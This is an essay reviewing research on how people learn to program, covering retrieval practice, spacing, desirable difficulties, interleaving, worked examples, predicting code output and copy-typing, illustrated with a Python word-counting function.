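Transfer in this research can mean drawing inferences from a studied text, as in an experiment by Karpicke and Blunt that Shanks and colleagues describe. Some students read a science text and recalled it, then did both again. Others spent the same total time reading the text and drawing a diagram of how its concepts were connected. A week later, those who had recalled the text did better both on questions about what it stated and on questions that required inferences from it. Changing `count_words` to count letters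 is perhaps comparable to answering an inference question, but designing a new program requires much more.

### Testing and quizzing in programming courses

A direct test of retrieval practice in programming would randomly assign people to two groups and have both study the same function. One group would then rewrite it from memory while the other reread it for the same length of time, and weeks later both would write it from memory. Three studies of programming courses test the question less directly by comparing exam or quiz schedules.

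Smith, Emeka and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Testing Frequency on Programming Performance and Students’ Behavior*, compared two semesters of a large introductory Python course. In autumn 2021, students had four exams, each with a short quiz the week before. In spring 2022, they had one midterm and a final. The instructor, lectures, labs and weekly homework were the same, so the spring students also wrote plenty of code, and they had optional quizzes for self-assessment. Not counting a short introductory exam, both semesters had five hours of exams.

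The researchers compared exams from about the same point in each semester. On questions that required a whole program, the frequently tested students scored 11.0 points higher around the middle of the course and 9.8 points higher at the end. On questions that required a single line of code, they scored 9.1 and 13.5 points higher. On tracing questions, they scored 8.1 and 4.3 points higher. Most of these differences are a little under 0.3 standard deviations.

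The students were not randomly assigned to a semester, but the two groups scored about the same on an identical exam in the third week (87.2 for the frequently tested students and 88.1 for the others), which is somewhat reassuring. A bigger problem is that the later exams differed between the semesters. The spring final drew on questions that the autumn students had answered in two separate exams, so the autumn students had less to revise for each one. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much either group would have remembered a month later.

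It is also unclear whether retrieval was responsible, because the exams may have helped mainly by making students study. Students in the autumn semester spent slightly more time reading the textbook (386 minutes versus 363) and were less likely to click through its exercises just to get the points.

Most earlier research in other subjects found that adding more midterms made no difference to final exam scores. Smith and colleagues suspect that programming is different because each topic builds on the last, so a student who learns loops properly will find the next topic easier. Shanks and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment that supports a similar idea. Students watched a statistics lecture in four parts, and after each of the first three they either answered questions or restudied the main points. Both groups then answered questions on the fourth part. Those who had answered questions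 earlier scored 89%, and those who had restudied scored 65%.

Li and colleagues randomly split 200 first-year non-engineering students into two C programming classes with the same lecturer. Both classes could answer the same 228 multiple-choice questions in a phone app. Students had to predict a program's output, find an error, complete some code or show that they knew a concept. A teaching assistant encouraged them to practise, every three days in one class and weekly in the other. In the final exam, the class encouraged every three days averaged 85.7 out of 100, and the other averaged 77.4.

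Many students in the second class had done too few of the questions, so the researchers dropped everyone who had completed less than 70%. That removed 7 students from the first class and 23 from the second. The gap shrank to about six points but remained significant. Dropping more students from one class than the other spoils a random comparison. In this case, though, the dropped students were probably less diligent, and more of them came from the class that did worse, so removing them would tend to shrink the gap.

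The experiment is better evidence for spacing than for retrieval, because both classes answered quiz questions and neither spent the time rereading. Both also wrote or debugged code for homework every week. Only 30 of the 100 marks in the final exam required students to write code. The gap between the classes is in the total mark, so it could have come largely from the multiple-choice questions, which resembled the practice. The more frequent messages may also have made students work harder, although the two groups reported similar other study time.

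*Teach Students to Study Using Quizzes, Study Behavior Visualization, and Reflection* (Moraes, Lionelle and colleagues, 2023) followed students in an introductory Java course for people with some programming experience. Students could repeat each of the 11 quizzes whenever and as often as they liked, and an app showed them graphs of when they had practised. By the end, 18 students had done at least 70% of the quizzes on three different days, and 29 had not, often because they repeated a quiz several times in one day.

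The quizzes involved no coding, but the course had a separate coding exam. All 18 students who had spaced their practice scored 8 out of 8, while the other 29 averaged 6.8. Answering quiz questions on different days is unlikely to have caused this difference by itself. The students chose whether to space their practice, and those who return to a quiz on three separate days probably also start programming assignments early and ask for help. The same paper mentions an instructor who tried to build recall into lectures by asking quick, ungraded questions, going from one student to the next until somebody knew the answer. Students in those classes earned course grades about 2.4 points higher than students without the questions, a much smaller difference than the one on the coding exam.

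## Desirable difficulties, and why easy practice feels like learning

After five minutes, students who had practised recalling a passage remembered less of it than students who had reread it, but after a week they remembered more. Other kinds of practice produce the same reversal. In *Memory and Metamemory Considerations in the Training of Human Beings* (1994), the psychologist Robert Bjork grouped them as "desirable difficulties", conditions that slow people down or cause more mistakes during practice but improve what they can remember or do later. His encyclopedia entry *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016) lists spacing, testing, mixing topics, varying how learners encounter the material, and giving feedback only some of the time.

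In an experiment by Kerr and Booth, eight- and twelve-year-olds threw beanbags at a target on the floor, which they couldn't see as they threw. Half always threw from the same distance, and the others threw from nearer and farther away. On a later test at the first group's distance, the second group did better, even though they had never practised at that distance. Perhaps they had learned how to adjust a throw.

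Most difficulties don't help in this way. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) call a difficulty desirable only if it triggers mental processes that support learning, understanding and remembering. The learner must also have the knowledge and skill to respond to it successfully. Without these, the same difficulty is undesirable.

### Storage strength and retrieval strength

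Elizabeth and Robert Bjork explain the reversals by proposing that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something and how firmly it connects to other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily they can bring it to mind now, which depends on how recently they used it and what reminders are around. After thirty years, the name of a best friend from primary school may have high storage strength but almost no retrieval strength. The address of a shop someone first visited this morning has high retrieval strength but little storage strength.

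What a person can do at any moment depends only on retrieval strength. Storage strength doesn't show, but it slows forgetting and speeds up relearning. The theory dates from 1992, and Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, restate its main assumptions:

- Storage strength never falls. When people forget something, they lose retrieval strength.
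- The easier something is to bring to mind, the less storage strength a person gains by studying or recalling it again.
- Recalling something raises both strengths more than restudying it does.

A made-up formula illustrates this. Let R be retrieval strength on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose each successful recall adds 10 × (1 − R) to storage strength. A learner who reads `counts[word] = 0` and writes it from memory ten seconds later, with R at 0.9, gains 1. If they wait until the next day, when R has dropped to 0.4, they gain 6, provided they can still recall the line.

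Help raises performance by making the answer easier to reach. With the function on the screen, or an AI model suggesting the next line, the learner can produce `counts[word] = 0` immediately and get the code right. But R is then in effect close to 1, so the gain in storage is close to 0, and the learner also misses the extra benefit of recalling the line from memory.

This argument applies only to answers the learner could have produced without help. Bjork and Bjork warn only against looking up answers that people could have worked out from what they already know and the cues in front of them. A beginner who has never seen the dictionary data type can't recall how it works, so they have to start by reading or hearing about it. If the theory is right, help reduces learning the most when the learner could almost have managed alone.

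The theory also predicts that if two people do equally well today, the one with less storage strength will forget faster. The evidence so far doesn't settle this. The bifurcation model explains Roediger and Karpicke's results without assuming different forgetting speeds, and Bergh and Vassar's overall quiz scores showed no sign of a difference in forgetting over two days.

### Mixing different kinds of problem

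Interleaving means arranging practice so that consecutive problems need different methods. In blocked practice, a student does a set of problems that all need the same method. *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) compared the two with college students learning formulas for the volumes of unusual solids, such as a cone with its top cut off. A week later, the students who had practised with mixed problems solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised in blocks.

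Mixing problems also spaces out each kind, which probably explains part of the benefit. Rohrer and Hartwig (2023), in *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, argue that students also benefit from having to choose a method. In one of their examples, a bug crawls 24 cm east and then 7 cm north, and students must find how far it is from where it started. Pythagoras' theorem gives the answer, 25 cm, but the problem doesn't mention a triangle, so students have to notice that the theorem applies. If the problem comes at the end of a worksheet on Pythagoras' theorem, they already know to use it.

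Rohrer and three colleagues tested interleaving in 54 seventh-grade mathematics classes in Florida, with 787 students. For about four months, all the classes did the same problems, but some did them mostly in mixed order and others mostly in blocks. Everyone then did the same review assignment and took an unannounced test a month later. The Institute of Education Sciences' *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2016) gives the scores as 61% for the mixed classes and 38% for the blocked classes, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations.

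That may be more than most schools should expect. In *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026), a follow-up with 813 students in eight school districts so far, the difference is only 0.18 and borderline statistically significant. These results are preliminary, and unlike the Florida trial, the follow-up delivers the problems through an online platform. But it covers many more schools and teachers, so its estimate is probably closer to what an ordinary school would see.

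Programming courses could use the same idea. In a chapter on dictionaries, every exercise needs a dictionary, so students can finish them all without learning when to use one. A mixed set might ask how often each word occurs in a text, which word is longest, and how many different words there are. All three exercises loop over words, but only the first calls for a dictionary. The second needs just a single variable, and the natural choice for the third is a set, a collection that ignores repeats. These experiments used mathematics, though, so we can only guess how much programmers would gain.

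### Hard-to-read fonts

Effort alone does not seem to be enough to improve memory, since making text harder to read does not reliably help people remember it. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, describe a 2011 study in which people remembered more of what they had read in awkward fonts. High-school students whose class materials used such fonts also did better in their assessments. But later results were mixed, and a 2018 review of 39 experiments found an average effect of about zero.

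That same year, a team of academics released Sans Forgetica, a back-slanted font with gaps in its letters, which they believed had the right amount of difficulty. In their first experiment, students remembered 69% of the word pairs in the new font and 68% of those in an ordinary one. In the second, students remembered 57% of the information from passages in Sans Forgetica and 50% from passages in Arial.

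Taylor and colleagues then ran four experiments with 882 people. Readers did rate Sans Forgetica as harder to read than Arial, but it didn't improve their memory:

| Material | Sans Forgetica | Arial |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, each shown for a tenth of a second | 40% | 51% |
| Facts from passages | 75% | 73% |
| Concepts from passages | 38% | 37% |

The word pairs in Sans Forgetica may have been especially hard to read because they were displayed briefly, but people read the passages at their own pace. *Sans Forgetica is not desirable for learning* (2020) found no benefit either.

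However, in an experiment with 231 people, *Is this going to be on the test?* found that the font helped those who weren't expecting a test. Perhaps people who expect one already read carefully, and the font slows down only those who would otherwise skim. Taylor also tested memory within minutes of reading, but the benefits of desirable difficulties often appear later. Taylor's paper cites one study in which awkward fonts helped more after two weeks. Such fonts may sometimes help, but they clearly don't help reliably.

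Filling in a missing vowel helps people remember a word because they have to find the word in memory. Reading the broken letters of Sans Forgetica doesn't help, because the whole word is in view and readers only have to make out its shape, which is no use to them on a later test.

Practicing recall can fail to help if people recall the wrong things. In *Testing Effects for Self-Generated Versus Experimenter-Provided Questions* (Myers, Hausman and Rhodes, 2023), students wrote their own questions about a passage and later answered them from memory. They did no better on the final test than students who reread the passage, and tended to do worse. This may be because their questions often missed what the test covered.

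### Useful and useless effort in programming

Suppose a learner studies `count_words`, then puts it away and tries to write it from memory. They have to remember that each word needs its own running count, that the count starts at zero, and that it goes up by one whenever the word appears. Recalling this takes effort, and they will need to recall it the next time they have to count something.

Now suppose the function works but Python can't find the text file. The learner checks the spelling, moves the file and reinstalls the editor, and after forty minutes discovers that the program is looking in a different folder. This may well have been harder than recalling the loop, but the learner never had to think about how the loop builds up its counts. They may have learned something about file paths, which is useful if they want to set up software but does little for their understanding of loops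 and dictionaries.

Whether a difficulty is desirable depends on what the learner is trying to learn. If an AI model finds the mistake in a file path in ten seconds, someone practising loops saves most of an hour and loses very little of that practice. If they also have the model write the loop, they skip the part they needed to practise. But for someone who doesn't yet understand loops, trying to recall how to write one may be as unproductive as hunting for the file, because they have too much to keep in mind at once.

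### Why easy practice feels like learning

A judgement of learning is a person's estimate of how well they have learned something, often given as a predicted test score. In Karpicke and Blunt's experiment with a science text, students who had practised recalling the text predicted lower scores than students who had drawn diagrams, reread the text several times or read it only once. Shanks and colleagues report that the recall group scored higher than all the other groups a week later.

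Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, found a similar mismatch in a course with 350 students in two lecture groups. For four weeks, one group's homework had three problems in a row on each topic, while the other group's changed topic with every problem. The groups then swapped for another four weeks. In each period, both groups did the same 84 problems and then took a surprise test with three new, harder problems. After each homework assignment, students rated how well they had learned the material.

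| | Weeks 1–4: blocked | Weeks 1–4: mixed | Weeks 5–8: blocked | Weeks 5–8: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework answers that were correct | 74% | 69% | 76% | 67% |
| Ratings of "well" or better | 57% | 51% | 48% | 40% |
| Average score on the surprise test | 43% | 54% | 27% | 47% |

A lecturer who looked only at the homework, or only asked the students, would have chosen blocked practice both times. Some of mixed practice's advantage on the tests may come from recency, because mixing spread each topic over later assignments, closer to the test. This matters less in the Florida trial, where every class did the same review a month before the test.

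Bjork and Bjork think that people make these mistakes because they confuse retrieval strength with storage strength. When an answer comes to mind easily, or a page reads smoothly the second time, people can feel that they have learned it even when they haven't. Psychologists call this ease fluency. Someone who reads an AI-written `count_words` may follow every line and feel that they know the function. But the lines are in front of them, so they haven't tested whether they could write them tomorrow.

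Telling people about the illusion does little to remove it. Bjork and Bjork describe an experiment in which people learned categories better from mixed practice but still believed blocked practice had worked better for them. Even when the researchers told them that 90% of learners do better with mixed practice, most stuck to their view, which meant believing they were among the other 10%. Students' habits fit this pattern. In a 2009 survey that Shanks and colleagues cite, 84% of university students said they reread when studying, and only 11% mentioned practising recall.

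Harder practice can help people judge their learning more accurately, though it may be discouraging. In an experiment by Simon and Bjork, people learned three keystroke patterns and predicted how they would do the next day. Those who had mixed the patterns predicted their scores quite closely, while those who had practised one pattern at a time were much too confident. Emeny, Hartwig and Rohrer (2021) found in *Spaced mathematics practice improves test scores and reduces overconfidence* that spacing out mathematics practice also made students less overconfident.

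### Is the idea circular?

If a difficulty counts as desirable only when it improves learning, then "desirable difficulties improve learning" is true by definition and explains nothing. Mixed practice qualifies simply because it helps, and the font Sans Forgetica is excluded because it doesn't. Requiring that learners be able to meet the difficulty seems to make the claim even harder to test, because a defender can blame any failed experiment on learners who weren't ready.

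I think this is a fair criticism of the word "desirable", but less so of the theory. Bjork's list names particular conditions in advance, so anyone can mix the problems on a worksheet and then test whether students learn more. Matlen's final results could still show that the benefit is too small to matter. The theory of two strengths also predicts that recall helps more on delayed tests than on immediate ones, and more when it is difficult but succeeds. Rowland's review of retrieval practice broadly supports both predictions. Researchers can also check whether learners are ready by measuring how much they recall in practice, before seeing their final scores.

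The theory was less useful for predicting how fonts would affect memory. The creators of Sans Forgetica thought that a small obstacle to reading would help people remember, and the theory gave them no clear reason to expect otherwise. Researchers also can't measure storage strength directly and must infer it from later performance, which makes it easy to explain a result after the fact.

To test the theory of desirable difficulties in programming, a researcher would have to specify beforehand what a difficulty makes learners do, whether they can do it, and whether the later test requires it. Suppose the learners have studied a function called `count_words` and can already explain what a dictionary is. If they have to fill in the line `counts[word] = 0` from memory, they practise recalling something they will need when they write the function again. If they read the complete function without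 syntax highlighting, reading is harder but they don't have to recall anything. The theory predicts that filling in the line will help them write the function a week later and that removing the highlighting won't. If removing the highlighting helped just as much, that would be good evidence against the theory.

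## When studying finished code teaches more than writing it

Most people in the experiments on generating and recalling could do the tasks they were given, but a beginner may not be able to write working code from scratch. If so, the premise that producing something teaches more than reading it might not hold for programming, at least for beginners.

### Too much to hold in mind

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, gives a reason to expect that studying finished code sometimes teaches more than writing it. People can hold only a few pieces of new information in mind at once, and they learn little when a task demands more. Part of the demand comes from the material itself (intrinsic load). The rest comes from how a teacher presents the material and from the tools the learner has to use (extraneous load).

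Intrinsic load depends mainly on element interactivity, the number of parts that a learner must hold in mind together for a task to make sense. It is low for vocabulary, because someone can learn the French word for bread without knowing the word for milk, and high for code. To understand `counts[word] += 1`, a beginner has to know that `counts` is a dictionary, that `word` holds a different word on each pass of the loop, that the square brackets look up that word's entry, that `+=` adds to the number already there, and that the two lines above make sure there is one. Element interactivity also depends on the person, since an experienced programmer just sees a counting loop.

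A student who writes code also has to operate the programming environment, interpret error messages and solve technical problems, as Tucker (2022) points out in *Prediction versus Production for Teaching Computer Programming*. These tasks take attention away from understanding what the code does.

### The worked-example effect

A worked example gives learners the solution, so they can study how it works instead of searching for it. In a 1985 algebra study by Sweller and Cooper, students who alternated between studying a solved problem and solving a similar one did better than students who only solved problems. Researchers have since found this worked-example effect many times among novices, and those who studied examples often needed less study time and effort, according to *Testing After Worked Example Study Does Not Enhance Delayed Problem-Solving Performance* (van Gog, Kester and colleagues,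 2015).

Experiments have also compared different orders of studying examples and solving problems. On an immediate test, students who only studied examples did as well as students who solved a problem after each example. Both groups did better than students who tried each problem before seeing the example and students who only solved problems.

In many of these experiments, the problem-solvers were at a disadvantage because nobody showed them the right answers. *The effects of retrieval versus study on analogical problem solving* (Corral, Carpenter and St. Hilaire, 2023) removed this disadvantage. It used puzzles that look different but have the same solution. In one, a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays that would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and the answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Everyone studied one solved puzzle. Some people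 then studied two more solved puzzles, while others tried to solve those two before seeing the solutions. A week later, 106 people attempted a fourth puzzle, and both groups did equally well.

The people who solved puzzles spent about nine minutes practising and those who studied examples spent about seven, so studying was slightly more efficient. In a later experiment, with no delay, solving helped people repeat the puzzles they had practised but didn't help them with a new one. So feedback seems to remove the advantage of studying examples, but it doesn't necessarily make solving problems more effective than studying them.

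The worked-example effect also fades as learners gain knowledge, and can reverse. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* notes that examples seem to help students who know little but sometimes hinder those who already know enough. Someone who has written five counting loops has nothing to work out when reading a sixth, and could have spent that time recalling the pattern themselves.

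### The dispute over complex material

After a learner has studied one example, the worked-example effect suggests studying a second, but the testing effect suggests solving a problem with the method from the first, because that requires retrieving the method rather than restudying it.

Van Gog and Kester (2012), in *A test of the testing effect*, had 40 students either study worked examples only or solve a similar problem after each example. The two groups did equally well on a test five minutes later, but the students who had only studied examples did better on a test a week later. This is the opposite of what Roediger and Karpicke had found with texts.

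Van Gog, Kester and their colleagues followed this up with four experiments. In the first three, university students learned to find the faulty component in an electrical circuit, a task rather like debugging. In the fourth, vocational students learned to calculate probabilities. Some students in each experiment spent all their time studying examples, while others spent part of it solving problems, without seeing the answers afterwards. The table shows their average scores a week later.

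| Problems solved in practice | Problems in the final test | Studied examples only | Also solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar problem after each example | Similar | 50% | 51% |
| The same problem after each example | Same | 43% | 57% |
| The same problem after each example | Similar | 39% | 37% |
| The same problem after each example, with an extra test for everyone straight after practice | Same | 64% | 71% |
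| The same problem after each example, with an extra test for everyone straight after practice | Similar | 58% | 63% |
| Two similar problems after four examples | Similar | 60% | 68% |
| Two of the same problems after four examples | Similar | 52% | 53% |
| Two similar probability problems after four examples | Similar | 38% | 50% |

Solving problems led to better results in seven of the eight comparisons, but no experiment found a reliable difference between the two methods. Van Gog and colleagues pooled the comparisons and found an advantage of 5.8 percentage points (d = 0.19), with a plausible range from just below zero to about 12.

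In the second experiment, students who took the extra test scored 64% a week later, against 44% for those who didn't, but they had also spent longer on the circuits. In the third experiment, the students who didn't take a test studied more examples instead, and the two groups' scores no longer differed reliably.

In the same journal issue, van Gog and Sweller argued that the testing effect shrinks as element interactivity rises, and may disappear when material is very complex. Part of their evidence came from a text about black holes. Filling in missing words slowed students' forgetting when the text's sentences were in random order, but didn't help when they were in their proper order.

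Karpicke and Aue (2015), in *The Testing Effect Is Alive and Well with Complex Materials*, replied that van Gog and Sweller had no way of measuring element interactivity and had judged it intuitively. Van Gog and Sweller had rated filling in single words as high in element interactivity but recalling or summarising a whole text as low, which looks backwards. None of the worked-example experiments had compared simple material with complex material. Karpicke and Blunt had come close, using some texts that listed facts and others that described a process step by step, and practising recall helped with both. In another experiment, medical students who had practised recalling clinical knowledge were better at diagnosing simulated patients six months later.

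Karpicke and Aue also objected that students in most of the worked-example experiments had solved a problem immediately after studying an example, when they might not have needed to retrieve anything from memory. Even so, Karpicke and Aue calculated that the pooled results were about four times as likely if solving problems had a small benefit as if it had none.

Rawson (2015), in *The Status of the Testing Effect for Complex Materials*, also concluded that the evidence didn't justify the claim that retrieval stops helping with complex material. Bedwell (2018), in *The Role of Material Complexity*, ran three experiments and found no sign of this, but Karpicke supervised the work, so it isn't fully independent.

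Karpicke and Aue have the better argument about complex material in general, but their explanation of the worked-example results is less convincing. If the solutions had still been fresh in students' minds, the practice problems should have been easy. But in the first of the four experiments, students scored only 35% on the first practice problem and 66% on the second. Many probably hadn't understood the method yet, and by Rowland's figures, such practice does little good unless learners then see the answers. The fourfold odds don't change this conclusion much, because they compare no benefit with a benefit of at most 0.20, which would also be small.

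If poor understanding was the problem, solving should help more once learners have grasped the method. A classroom experiment in primary schools, *After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term problem-solving performance* (2025), found this pattern. After five minutes, pupils who had solved practice problems and pupils who had studied worked examples did not differ significantly in performance. After a week, those who had solved problems did better, even on a fairly complex task.

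### What the learner wants, and when

The better method may also depend on what someone is trying to learn. In *Matching Learning Strategies to Learning Goals*, Yeo and Fazio describe experiments in which college students studied a solved probability problem about an airport. Some had to memorize the text. They then either recalled or restudied it three times, and a week later those who had recalled it remembered more.

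Other students had to learn the method so that they could solve new problems. They practiced three more times, either by solving a problem or by studying its solution. Those who studied solutions did better on an immediate test. A week later, students who had solved the same airport problem every time did better than those who had reread its solution, but solving and studying worked equally well for students whose problems had different settings, such as phone calls to a hospital or a fire station.

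Yeo and Fazio think that solving problems helps people remember the steps, while comparing varied examples helps them see the principle, which they can use to rebuild steps they have forgotten. For `count_words`, a learner would then get more from reading three different functions that count things than from reading the same one three times. According to Matuschak's *The optimal learning strategy depends on learning goals and processes*, a set of notes on Yeo and Fazio's 2019 paper, studying varied examples had a bigger advantage when students were less successful at solving the problems.

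A newer experiment separates learning a rule from practising it. Nebel's *Retrieval Practice vs. Worked Examples* summarises a 2026 paper by Cao and Carvalho, who invented a language and a kind of arithmetic so nobody knew the rules beforehand. When people were taught the rules first, answering questions with feedback led to better results on new problems than studying worked examples. When people had to work out the rules themselves, studying worked examples led to better results than answering the same question repeatedly, but not better than answering varied questions. The final test came shortly after practice, so it measured how well people learned the rules, not how long they remembered them.

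In the university biology class mentioned earlier, which Carpenter and colleagues studied in 2016, only the strongest students gained more from recalling than from copying. What students already knew could also explain this result.

### Predicting what code will do

All of this evidence comes from other subjects. In programming, the most direct challenge to the idea that beginners learn best by writing code is an experiment Tucker ran at the University of California, Los Angeles. She recruited students from psychology courses without telling them that the lesson would involve programming. Of the 166 who signed up, she excluded 45 who didn't finish, took more than one sitting or finished in under ten minutes, which left 121.

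The lesson introduced R, a language for statistics, in four short modules on printing text, arithmetic, storing values and working with lists of values. Tucker randomly assigned students to one of two versions. In one, they read code, predicted its output from five options, ran it, and reported the actual output. In the other, they saw example code, modified it or wrote their own, ran it, and reported the output. Everyone then saw the correct code and output with the same explanation.

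After the lesson, students took a 16-question test and then tried to find as many correct solutions to a new coding problem as they could.

| Average | Predicted the output | Modified or wrote code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers during the lesson | 11.3 | 14.2 |
| Score on the test, out of 16 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Correct solutions to the new problem | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Length of the whole session | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |
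| Rating of extraneous load, from 0 to 10 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

These averages give effect sizes of about d = 0.36 for the test and 0.47 for the new problem. The difference on the test was only just statistically significant, and the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 2.75 questions. The result on the new problem is somewhat firmer. It's also more surprising, because the students who were better at producing code had spent the lesson predicting its output. If people improved only at what they had practised, the other group should have done better.

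The predictors also gave more correct answers than the others after the lesson, despite giving fewer during it. This looks like a desirable difficulty, though the practice scores aren't really comparable, because predictors had to be right before running the code, while the others got credit if their code produced the expected output.

Tucker tested everyone in the same sitting, so the experiment did not measure retention. The predictors' sessions were eight minutes longer on average, which could be due to chance but may also have given them more time to learn. A better-designed writing task might have closed the gap. The writers' instructions changed from one activity to the next, while the predictors always had the same task, and some students complained that the coding window was slow. Tucker had also turned off the automatic messages that tell students whether their code is correct.

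Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2024) later published the experiment in a journal under the same title. Their abstract describes the participants as having no coding experience, although 31 of the 121 had said they were familiar with R. Most were beginners, so the results may not hold for people who can already program.

*Less Talk, More Code* reports that practice in writing code beat videos and visualisations. This seems to conflict with Tucker's result, but Tucker's predictors had to work out the output for themselves.

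That is why predicting is more active than just reading. Suppose a teacher shows a learner `count_words` and asks what `counts` will contain after the first three words of "the cat the dog". The learner has to follow the loop, remember that "the" already has an entry, and commit to an answer, which should be 2 for "the" and 1 for "cat". Someone who thinks each pass resets the count will say 1 for both, then discover the mistake when they run the code. Someone with the same misconception who only reads the function could finish it without noticing the mistake.

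To predict the output, the learner also has to recall what `+=` does, and Tucker suggests that this retrieval may explain part of the benefit. In the terms used for word lists, the learner generates the output instead of the code. Tucker had no group that only read code, so her experiment can't show that reading it is better than writing it. It does suggest that beginners can learn to write code without much practice writing it, as long as they have to produce something, such as a predicted output.

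Teachers can use peer instruction to ask a whole class for predictions at once. Students answer a question and then discuss it with their neighbours. Brown and Wilson (2018), in *Ten Quick Tips For Teaching Programming*, call this the best method so far for large classes.

### Between reading and writing

Teachers can also make finished code easier to learn from by adding subgoal labels, short notes that say what each group of lines is for:

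```python
def count_words(text):
    # Start with no counts
    counts = {}
    # Go through the text, one word at a time
    for word in text.split():
        # Make sure this word has an entry
        if word not in counts:
            counts[word] = 0
        # Add one for this occurrence
        counts[word] += 1
    return counts
```

The labels let a beginner think about one purpose at a time instead of every symbol at once. Without them, a beginner may see only a sequence of commands that happens to count words. The labels should also help the learner transfer the solution to new problems. To count letters instead, the learner has to change how the loop goes through the text, and the label shows where that happens. Apart from the variable's name, the rest can stay the same.

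A Parsons problem asks for more. The learner gets all the lines of a program in the wrong order and has to rearrange them:

```text
counts[word] += 1
return counts
if word not in counts:
counts = {}
for word in text.split():
counts[word] = 0
```

The learner doesn't have to remember how to spell `split` or where the colons go, but does have to see that `counts = {}` belongs before the loop and `return counts` after it. If `return counts` ends up inside the loop, the function stops after the first word. The exercise reduces cognitive load by removing typing and syntax, but it keeps the structure the learner needs to understand the function. It gives no practice in recalling syntax, so someone who can solve the puzzle may still be unable to write the code.

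Fading, or gradually removing lines from an example, is another way to move from reading code to writing it. A learner first studies the whole function, then fills in one missing line, then two, and eventually writes all of it. Van Gog and colleagues describe fading as an effective way to learn problem-solving from examples, but by 2015 researchers hadn't systematically tested its effect on retention after a day or more.

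*Retrieval Practice in Stepwise Worked Examples Improves Learning* tests a related method, in which learners try to produce each step of a solution before seeing it. This addresses two weaknesses of the earlier experiments, where students had to solve whole problems and often couldn't check their answers. A programmer could do the same by covering `count_words` with a sheet of paper and trying to write each line before uncovering it.

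### When to read and when to write

Reading is the better use of time when a learner can't yet write much of the code. Learners can check this by putting the function away and trying to write it. Someone who gets stuck after two lines of `count_words` would probably learn more by studying it again, along with another function that counts something else, than by spending an hour on the missing lines. Based on Rowland's figures, a rough threshold may be about half the code, though the figures come mostly from simpler material and apply only when learners don't see the answers. A learner who checks the original after each attempt can start writing earlier.

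Reading more also makes sense when the aim is to recognise a pattern or choose between approaches, because a learner can compare several finished programs in the time it takes to write one. If someone needs the method only for the next hour, Yeo and Fazio's immediate results favour studying examples.

But the reader has to do something with the code. Predicting its output, explaining what a line is for or guessing the next line will expose a misunderstanding, while skimming code before pasting it in may not. Once someone can produce most of `count_words` unaided, another reading adds little, and writing it from memory would be better.

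## Whether typing code out by hand helps

Many programming books recommend typing out the examples by hand instead of pasting them, which is something between reading code and writing it. In *The Hard Way Is Easier*, from *Learn Python the Hard Way*, the programmer Zed Shaw tells beginners to type in each file exactly and make it run. Shaw warns that if you paste the exercises, "you might as well not even do them". In *Learn Python 3 the Hard Way* (2017), Shaw also tells readers not to use an IDE, an editor with built-in help for programmers.

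Someone who copies `count_words` by typing it out presses more than a hundred keys. They also have to notice that the `for` line ends in a colon and that one line has `+=` where another has `=`. Someone writing the function in an empty file also has to work out or remember the code.

When people say that typing code helped them learn, they could be crediting the finger movements, the close attention, or the work of devising and recalling what to type. In *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), a study of novices using the code-suggestion tool Copilot, one student said that typing out your own code "helps you memorize little things and details". It's hard to tell whether typing the code or thinking of it helped. Copying involves no devising or recalling, so Shaw's advice to copy code depends on the finger movements and the attention.

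### What the fingers learn

Copying code by hand gives practice in typing it. Edwards, Leinonen and colleagues (2020), in *Programming Versus Natural Language*, recorded the keystrokes of 367 students in Utah and Finland as they wrote programs and short essays. In code, the students tended to type the same pair of letters more slowly than in prose, and they took longer to notice and delete typing mistakes. With practice, they got faster at typing common pieces of code.

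Faster typing might also help with harder tasks. NC State University's *CS Exercise Effectiveness* compares typing exercises to the scales that beginning pianists practise long before they compose anything. A student who no longer has to think about where the brackets go has a lower cognitive load and more attention left for the problem.

But pressing keys doesn't improve memory by itself. In one of the eight experiments in *The Production Effect* (MacLeod, Gopie and colleagues), people studied a list of words and gave the same response to some of them each time, such as saying "yes" or pressing a key. They remembered those words no better than words they had read silently.

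### Typing words and remembering them

People tend to remember a word better if they say, write or type it than if they read it silently. MacLeod and colleagues found this benefit when people said the words, and named it the production effect. In experiments on the generation effect, people have to come up with the word themselves, but here they have it in front of them, which makes the task much like copy-typing.

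Forrin, MacLeod and Ozubko (2012), in *Widening the boundaries of the production effect*, tested whether typing words helps people remember them. Twenty-six students saw 80 words one at a time, typed the blue ones and silently read the white ones. Straight afterwards, they recognised 80% of the typed words and 69% of the silently read words. Extra time can't explain the gap, because the typed words were on the screen for about 2.5 seconds on average and the silently read words for four seconds. Seeing the word twice can't explain it either, because the researchers showed a second copy of each white word to match the one that typing produced. Writing by hand and spelling aloud helped about as much as typing.

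Forrin and colleagues think that typing a word makes it stand out, so when the word appears in the test, people can remember typing it and conclude that it was on the list. This helps with recognising words, but programmers need to know when to use `split`, and they gain little from just recognising it.

*A Feature-Space Theory of the Production Effect in Recognition* (Caplan and Guitard, 2024) treats a word as a set of features of its sound, spelling and meaning. People store only the features they pay attention to. Saying a word aloud mainly adds features of sound to what they store, and typing it would presumably add features of spelling. If the same is true of code, typing out a copy of `text.split()` should improve a learner's memory for the dot and the empty brackets more than for what the command does. This is an extrapolation, since Caplan and Guitard worked out their model mostly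 for spoken words.

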